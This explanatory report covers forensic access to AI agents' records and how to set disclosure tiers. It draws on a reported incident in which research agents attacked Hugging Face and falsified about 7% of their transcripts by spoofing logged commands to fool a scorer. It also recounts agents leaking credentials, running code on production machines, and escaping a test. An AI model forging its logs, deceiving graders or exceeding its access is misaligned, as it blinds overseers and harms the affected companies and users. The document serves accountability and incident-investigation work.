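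OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR noted several redactions in the text, including some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The report's redaction statement says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

A redaction statement doesn't cover what an investigator decides to leave out. METR acknowledges that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Even a report with few redactions may therefore be less critical than one by an investigator who doesn't need to be invited back.

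OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but includes less of the evidence. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the real messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST".

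All the forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests. It saw no agent succeed in rewriting its transcript afterwards, though some tried. But a better forgery would be harder to find, and METR can't rule out that it missed some. Even at 7%, an investigator who opened 20 of these transcripts at random would have had a good chance of including at least one altered one:

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

Hashes wouldn't have caught these forgeries, because the entries were false from the start. Keeping the agent from accessing the software that writes the log matters more. This is fairly easy for an agent that only sends messages and makes payments, like the hotel's. An agent that can run its own code needs much stronger separation from that software, preferably with a second log on a machine it can't access.

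Records held by someone else are another protection. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the same date. The agents could not have written both records, so the date is much more reliable than if it came from the transcripts alone.

The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, and often wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. One considered supplying a "sanitized fake trajectory". METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about anyone grading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The raw traces helped to expose the tampering with the rest of the record, which is a good reason to give an investigator the traces as well as the action log. Traces may help less with newer models that write down less of their reasoning.

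### What Hugging Face had to work out for itself

Hugging Face had to begin its investigation with its own records. According to Forlini, its technical account contains specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. The account came out four weeks before the reports by OpenAI and METR, so it couldn't draw on them.

A victim's logs can show what reached its servers, but not what the attackers said to each other elsewhere. OpenAI's report added that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's report added the motive, without which Hugging Face might reasonably have suspected an attempt to steal its customers' models.

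On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face the likely source of the attack and warned it to replace certain credentials. This was probably the most useful information OpenAI gave it that day, and also the simplest. An agent had posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials to the message board ten days earlier. An injured party needs to know immediately, before anyone has established the cause, whose agent was responsible, which of the party's systems, data and credentials the agent touched, and what happened to any copies. The developer can disclose all of this without revealing how it trained the model.

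The injured party also has a claim to know why the harm happened, since it may want compensation or need to decide whether to deal with the same company again. But an independent investigator can read the agent's reasoning and report the answer. If the mill's price leaked, for instance, the investigator could, without revealing the hotel's £9 ceiling, tell the mill whether the agent had used the price as a bargaining tactic.

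Some injured parties never hear from the company responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) notes that independent researchers recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Next Web describes a group of suspicious accounts that edited a wiki and set up backup pages when moderators deleted their work. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can choose such a name, and many other companies use the same cloud, so the wiki's operators could only guess whom to ask for records.

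### Whether the inquiry was independent enough

METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they asked. The Decoder reports that METR had recently proposed independent reviews of the most serious incidents. OpenAI was not obliged to agree to one.

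Critics thought the terms were too narrow for an independent inquiry, since it covered only a short period and seven questions, and the company under investigation could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. They also objected to relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, because an analyst biased towards the agents it is investigating could hide the worst of what they did. Some wanted something closer to an air accident investigation, which doesn't need the airline's consent.

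METR compared the inquiry with what developers had allowed before, while the critics compared it with what other industries require. The inquiry provides good evidence on the seven questions, but it can't show that the behaviour was isolated or that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the agreed scope left out both.

The limit on scope seems a more serious weakness than the limit on quotations. Suppose the hotel's operator let an investigator read everything from the day the mill's price leaked, but nothing from any other day. The investigator could fully explain that leak without learning that the agent had told five other sellers the same price. An investigator should at least be able to extend the date range if the evidence points beyond it.

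There has been some pressure for public investigations. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal investigative agency.

### What each level of access can establish

How much an investigator can prove depends mainly on what they can reach, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They use the familiar names for levels of access, but by grey-box they mean the records of an agent's work, without the model itself:

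| Access | What the investigator has | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, its training data and the records of its use | Whether training or tampering with the model contributed to the harm |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored notes, tool calls and configuration | How the incident unfolded, and whether a planted instruction or a corrupted note contributed |
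| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | That harmful behaviour occurred and perhaps that it recurs, but not whether the model or its inputs caused it |

In one example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds a suspicious entry in the assistant's documents but shows that this entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The model's developer has white-box access and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. An outside regulator with only black-box access can show a harmful pattern, but the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

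Even white-box methods don't automatically provide proof. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that ways of tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Nobody has yet tested their framework on a large set of real investigations.

METR had roughly grey-box access to the Hugging Face evidence, plus raw reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the reports by METR and OpenAI and found no mention of activations, so there is no public sign that anyone examined the model's internals. Examining them might not have helped much. Henry cites Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long, complicated tasks.

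In the towel case, the mill has only black-box access. It can see that the linen supplier knew the £7.20 price, but a former hotel employee could have told the supplier. The operator's log could show whether the agent revealed the price. If it did, only the developer could find out whether training had encouraged the agent to reveal it.

The evidence also disappears at different speeds. Activations may be gone before the next request, and the exact text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Logs last longer, and an agent's memory survives but keeps changing. The weights and training data last longest, but the developer normally doesn't share them. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to reach.

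The mill should therefore ask the operator to preserve the records before asking to see them. The operator can freeze the log, the configuration and every version of the memory without revealing any of the hotel's secrets. It should also keep the encrypted reasoning and ask the developer to keep the key. The two sides can decide who may read what once they have found an investigator they both trust.

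### Why accountability depends on examination

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder for people to scrutinise. They point to a series of incidents in 2026. Besides OpenAI's cases, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

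The leaked price shows why this matters for ordinary agents too, since the message in the log could be identical whoever was at fault. If the hotel told its agent to use the mill's offer as leverage, the hotel would be to blame. If the linen supplier planted an instruction that tricked the agent into revealing the offer, the supplier would be to blame. If the model used the tactic without any such instruction, the mill might have a claim against the operator or the developer.

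An obvious objection to O'Keefe and Winter's position is that the law can compensate victims without finding out why they were harmed. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. A court could similarly make operators pay for any harm their agents do, and the mill would get its money without anyone reading a reasoning trace.

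But such a rule wouldn't help anyone prevent the next leak. It would also let the hotel or the supplier escape blame for a deliberate act, and it would be useless to wiki owners who can't identify the operator. METR could explain the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had written down their reasons. If a later model did the same thing without writing down its reasons, investigators with the same access might know what it did but not why.

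### Reporting duties in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

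It isn't clear that the law required any of these reports. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. "Property" appears to mean physical things, so a hacking attack might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation) argues that the rule is meant to warn regulators about dangerous models, so it should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

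The Act may also not cover models that aren't on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was released publicly on 9 July, and LawAI thinks its involvement probably brought the whole incident within the rules. An attack by unreleased models alone might go unreported.

Developers that sign the Code agree to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but they can document an incident without keeping every transcript.

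Separate rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or lending. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's draft guidance on reporting under Article 73 covers only these systems. Their providers must investigate serious incidents and, until they have informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Other articles require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The Act introduces its obligations in stages. An agent that buys towels is unlikely to count as high-risk.

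### Reporting duties in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim needn't wait for the developer to do it.

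The law would often not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. LawAI explains that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and that the catastrophic risk category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard for a developer to judge.

LawAI points out that even a required report can be very brief. The developer only has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, say whether the model was in internal use, and briefly describe the events in plain language. The state keeps these reports out of public records and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A victim therefore can't use the law to obtain the developer's account.

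The law also doesn't require developers to preserve the evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds the same weakness in several US states, whose laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents. LawAI proposes that developers preserve evidence for five years and that the state gain the power to compel records and testimony.

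These duties fall on the developers of powerful models, not on the small firm that operates the hotel's agent. If the agent leaked the head housekeeper's sick leave, data protection law in the UK and the EU could require notice to the regulator within 72 hours, and to the housekeeper if the risk to her was high. No such law requires notice if the agent leaks the mill's £7.20 offer. Unless its contract with the hotel requires notice of a leak, the mill may find out only when another customer asks for the same price.

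## Drawing up a disclosure schedule

A disclosure schedule is an advance agreement on who may see which of an agent's records, in what form and on what condition, so that nobody has to negotiate access during a sale or a dispute. The mill would be better off if the hotel and its operator had agreed, before the towel order, what to tell a supplier whose price leaked.

### How courts and merging companies share secrets

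Courts have long had to let one company's lawyers study a rival's secrets during a lawsuit. US courts do this with a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what they may do with them. One template, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, has up to three levels of protection. Employees of the other company may read "confidential" documents if they need them for the case and sign a promise to obey the order. "Attorneys' eyes only" material goes mainly to outside lawyers, the court and experts the owner has had a chance to object to. Source code has its own level, and reviewers read it in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. Anyone who breaks the signed promise risks punishment for contempt of court.

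Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem, because they may remain competitors until the deal closes. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, advise them to use a clean team, a small group that may read sensitive data such as prices and costs. Its members can't be responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. Other employees get reports that combine the figures and hide customers' names, and lawyers check each report first. The FTC also recommends sharing less early on, when there are many bidders, and more once only a few remain.

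These arrangements sometimes fail. According to the same California court's *Apple, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2014), Samsung's lawyers posted an expert report in March 2012 without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences. They emailed instructions for opening it to more than 90 Samsung employees, and over 200 unauthorised people eventually received the report. The ABA Journal reports that Samsung and its law firm had to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in litigation costs over the leak.

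Another document in the case listed Apple's licences without the companies' names. A Samsung lawyer said he had recognised Nokia's because it was the only one in euros. Deleting the mill's name from the hotel's log could fail to hide its identity in the same way if only one mill made the hotel an offer in the autumn.

### Listing the records

The operator begins by listing which records exist, who holds them, whose secrets they contain and who could have altered them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, distinguishes an agent's own account from internal records, external confirmation and re-performance (rerunning a decision to see whether the result matches). In the towel order, the agent's note in memory that it "kept supplier prices confidential" is its own account, the operator's log is an internal record, and the bank's receipt is external confirmation.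 If two records can answer the same question and reveal equally little, the schedule should name the one the agent couldn't have altered.

Some useful records won't exist unless the operator plans for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that few systems support audits well. Without a record of where each note came from, an auditor can see only what the memory contains now. The operator could solve this by saving the source, date and job with every note.

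*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further and asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. That would help an investigator but also leave more data to steal. Each record on the list therefore needs a deletion date, and the operator can suspend deletion if it expects a dispute.

### Ranking the requesters

A requester's rank depends on what it could lose by seeing nothing and what harm it could do with what it sees. The linen supplier could lose towels worth £4,680, which justifies some questions, but it could also use the hotel's £9 ceiling to raise its price. An auditor has less at stake in the order and little use for the ceiling.

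US patent law has a good test of the second factor. Judge Richard Linn (2010), in *In re Deutsche Bank*, considered whether lawyers who read a rival's secrets for a lawsuit could also handle patent applications for their own client. The worry was that people can't easily put aside what they have learned, even if they mean to. The court therefore asks whether each lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking", such as setting prices or designing products. It looks at the lawyer's work rather than job title, and weighs the risk against the harm to a client that would have to find another lawyer.

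By this test, the supplier's sales agent should see very little, however honest it is, because it sets the price. The supplier's credit department could see more if it kept the information from the sales staff. For software agents, this separation has to include memory, because anything shown to a credit-checking agent that shares its notes with the sales agent is in effect shown to both.

### Choosing the least revealing form

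For each question, the operator should start with the form of disclosure that reveals least and move to another only if that one can't answer it. Payment companies are already building such a form to show whether an agent acted within its authority. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a signed record of what a buyer authorised an agent to do. Mastercard's Pablo Fourez writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) that it shares only the minimum details, and only when someone needs them, for example to investigate fraud. Kaushik, of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, explains that a shop and a card issuer can each get a different view of the record. The record would show the linen supplier that the order was within the agent's authority, but not whether the agent had an instruction to dispute the invoice later.

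The same idea can work for other records. The IETF's *AAC Selective Disclosure* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a signed record of an agent's action in which the holder can reveal each field separately. The holder could show a regulator every field and an auditing partner only the outcome. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also argue that one record rarely suits every audience. They want each view of the record to carry the same action identifier. A supplier and an investigator could then confirm that they were discussing the same payment, even if they saw different fields.

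For the hotel's agent, the schedule might look like this:

| Requester | Layer | Form | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Configuration, action log, memory | Full record | Any time |
| Linen supplier | Configuration | Signed proof that the agent may spend £4,680 | After agreement on the price |
| Linen supplier | Configuration and memory | Answer to one question: is there an instruction to cheat a seller? | Once per order, before shipping, from a checker both sides accept |
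| Marketplace | Configuration | Signed proof of the model, tools and lasting instructions, with the instructions hashed | On admission and after each change |
| Marketplace | Action log | Redacted extract covering one order | After a complaint |
| Auditor | Configuration, action log, memory | Full record | Duty of confidence, and deletion within 60 days of the report |
| Auditor | Reasoning trace | Full record for selected orders | A finding that the other layers can't explain, and the developer's agreement |
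| Regulator | Layers within its legal powers | As the law requires | Formal request |
| Mill | Action log | Redacted extract with any message that used its price | Evidence of a leak |
| Head housekeeper | Any layer that mentions her | Redacted extract with the information about her | Her request |

The last row reflects UK and EU data protection law, which generally gives people a right to a copy of their own data. The table has no row for activations because none of these questions requires them. An auditor who wanted to examine the model itself, at level AL2 or AL3, would need a separate agreement with the developer.

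### Moving up a tier

A requester that wants more access should have to name the question its current tier left unanswered. Suppose the supplier asks about an instruction to cheat sellers, and the checker answers "YES". The supplier has a good reason to want an explanation, but it doesn't need to read the memory itself, because an auditor can read the passage and tell the supplier whether the checker was right.

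The California template shows how to handle such requests. A party that wants an expert to read "attorneys' eyes only" material must identify the expert and list the expert's employers and clients over the past five years. The owner has 14 days to object in writing, and the two sides then have seven days to discuss it. If they can't agree, the party that wants access can ask the judge. The owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

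Fourteen days is too long when the hotel needs towels by 1 March. The schedule could allow one working day before a sale and 14 days in a dispute. If the hotel hasn't agreed by the pre-sale deadline, the supplier should stay at its existing tier and be free to refuse the sale.

Anyone with an interest in a secret should be able to object to its disclosure. The hotel can object to disclosing its price ceiling, the operator to disclosing its program, and the developer to disclosing raw reasoning. The template gives an outsider with a confidentiality agreement notice and 14 days to seek protection before a party hands over the outsider's information. The mill should have the same chance. The head housekeeper shouldn't have to defend her medical privacy over a towel order, so the operator should remove her medical details without waiting for an objection.

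Ordinary software that applies the schedule should handle requests for disclosure, rather than the bargaining agent. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents competed over tasks on behalf of employees, with instructions not to reveal personal information. Of 135 agents, 41 revealed that their employee didn't want to work with a particular colleague. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 of these 41 and found that a procedural step had always triggered the disclosure, such as an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question from another agent. A linen supplier could easily ask such a question.

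An objection also needs someone to rule on it. For a towel order, this could be an arbitrator named in the contract, or the marketplace if it doesn't sell towels itself. Whoever rules may have to read material the requester can't see. In the Samsung case, the judge privately reviewed more than 20,000 pages that Samsung said were privileged. Few agent systems seem to offer anything comparable. Of 63 public papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. Companies may have unpublished procedures, but suppliers can't rely on them without knowing they exist.

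### What a deeper check is worth

Access to reasoning traces can be worth its cost in a larger deal. Suppose a hotel group's agent wants to buy $500,000 of furniture on credit, and the manufacturer would make $10,000 on the sale. (The figures are illustrative.) There is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden instruction never to pay, which would cost the manufacturer $500,000. The agent runs on an open-weight model, so the manufacturer can have a program check its reasoning traces. The check catches 60% of agents with such an instruction and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. The manufacturer won't sell after an alarm.

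A clean result lowers the probability of a hidden instruction from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.4%,

and an alarm raises it to

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 23%.

More than three-quarters of alarms would therefore concern honest buyers, who should have a chance to clear their names with an auditor.

The check prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $3,000. False alarms cost the manufacturer 0.99 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $198 in lost sales, so the check is worth about $2,800 to it.

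But the traces also contain the hotel group's secrets. Suppose giving the manufacturer the raw traces creates a 3% chance of a leak that would cost the group $150,000. The expected cost is $4,500, which is more than the check is worth. Running the same check in a TEE might reduce the chance of a leak to 0.2%, but not to zero, because the hardware and the software inside it can still fail. The expected cost of a leak is then $300. Running the check costs another $100, which leaves a benefit of about $2,400.

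Now suppose the agent would also get a login to the manufacturer's ordering system, and a hidden instruction to sabotage the system could cause a $5 million loss:

| | $500,000 loss | $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $198 | $198 |
| Net value if the manufacturer gets the raw traces | −$1,698 | $25,302 |
| Net value if the check runs in a TEE | $2,402 | $29,402 |

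With $5 million at stake, even handing over the raw traces is better than making the sale without a check. The TEE is still $4,100 better than handing them over, because it catches the same agents and costs less. A larger possible loss is therefore a good reason to check, but not a reason to use a more revealing check when a less revealing one works equally well. Without a TEE, handing over the traces would break even at a possible loss of about $783,000.

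The $5 million column also assumes that the manufacturer would otherwise make the sale. It shouldn't, because it would gain only $10,000, while its expected loss is $50,000 without a check and over $20,000 even after a clean result. The sale would make sense only if the check caught more than 80% of harmful agents. The manufacturer would do better to take the order by email and not give the agent a login. For the same reason, a supplier worried about payment might ask for a deposit before asking to see anyone's reasoning.

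These results depend on how much agents write down. If the possible loss were $500,000 and the check caught only 20% of harmful agents, running it in a TEE would be worth about $400. If it caught fewer than about 12%, it would cost more than it saved.

### Why neither side should set the tier alone

The manufacturer benefits from the check, while the hotel group bears the cost of a leak. If the manufacturer set the tier, it would have no financial reason to prefer the TEE, because raw traces would save it the $100 running cost and might also reveal the group's highest price. If the hotel group set the tier, it might show nothing, even though a check in a TEE would cost it only $300 in expected losses from leaks.

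One way to test a proposed tier is to ask whether the requester would pay for the access. The hotel group would need at least $4,500 to offset the risk of handing over its raw traces, but the manufacturer would pay at most about $2,800, so they couldn't agree on a price. For a check in a TEE, the group would need only $300 and the manufacturer could pay up to $2,700 after covering the running cost, so a $1,000 discount on the furniture would leave both better off.

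The schedule could get much the same result by making the requester liable for any leak its access causes. A manufacturer that had to cover the $150,000 would have a strong reason to choose the TEE. However, liability works only if someone can trace the leak.

Two companies can also agree on a tier that harms somebody else. A discount for the hotel group wouldn't compensate the mill for its leaked price or the head housekeeper for her loss of privacy. A marketplace or trade association could set minimum protections for third parties and bar buyers and sellers from waiving them.

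### Where the comparison with lawyers fails

A lawyer who signs a protective order and then breaks it risks punishment by the court and damage to their career. An agent faces neither risk, so a person or company has to sign for it and accept liability. The signer may not be able to keep the promise. The California template requires each recipient to return or destroy the documents within 60 days after a case ends and certify in writing that no copies remain. Alan Tillman, the defendant in the Airbnb case, couldn't certify what his AI provider's backup systems would keep. Robinson reports that the judge ordered him to move Airbnb's confidential files to where his AI tools couldn't reach them.

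Courts have started to write rules for this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) describes two decisions from March. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court banned both sides from uploading each other's documents to public AI tools, partly because the data may be impossible to retrieve once a model has trained on it. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed AI tools for confidential material only if the provider's contract prohibits training on it, restricts disclosure to others and guarantees deletion on request. The hotel could require the same terms of any auditor or supplier that uses a language model to read its records.

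For a narrow question, a program that runs in a TEE and deletes what it has read may also protect the hotel better than the most careful clean team.

Demands for reasoning traces can also make future traces less candid, whereas a signed contract stays the same whoever reads it later. An "attorneys' eyes only" level wouldn't prevent this loss of candor if sales still depended on what the attorneys found.

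### Signs of a bad schedule

A schedule that puts every requester in the top tier gives the linen supplier's sales agent the same access as an auditor and makes the records only as safe as the least careful reader keeps them. The opposite mistake is to mark everything secret. The California template prohibits mass labelling and allows penalties for clearly unjustified labels. A hotel that marked its delivery date "auditors only" would be equally unreasonable.

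It is also a bad sign if refusing to disclose counts as guilt. Unravelling already puts pressure on agents to disclose whatever they can, and a rule of this kind would add to that pressure. Suppose that 1% of agents have a harmful instruction, and that 80% of their operators refuse to show raw traces, compared with half of all other operators. A refusal then raises the probability of a harmful instruction only from 1% to

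(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6%.

After a refusal, a supplier may reasonably ask for payment on delivery, but not report the hotel for misconduct. Refusing a signed proof of authority is different, because an honest buyer loses almost nothing by supplying one. The schedule should therefore state the consequences of refusal at each tier. Protection can also make people more willing to disclose. The *Jeffries* court expected its ban on public AI tools to lead to fuller disclosure, because companies that fear a leak tend to hold back documents or black out too much.

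Finally, access should expire. An auditor who opened the agent's memory to investigate a complaint in March shouldn't still be able to read it in October, when it may contain prices from 50 more orders and notes about staff who have joined since. The supplier's access should end when the hotel pays for the towels, and the auditor's when the investigation closes. The schedule also needs an expiry date. If the operator switches to a model that writes down less of its reasoning, a trace check that was worth $2,400 might no longer be worth running.
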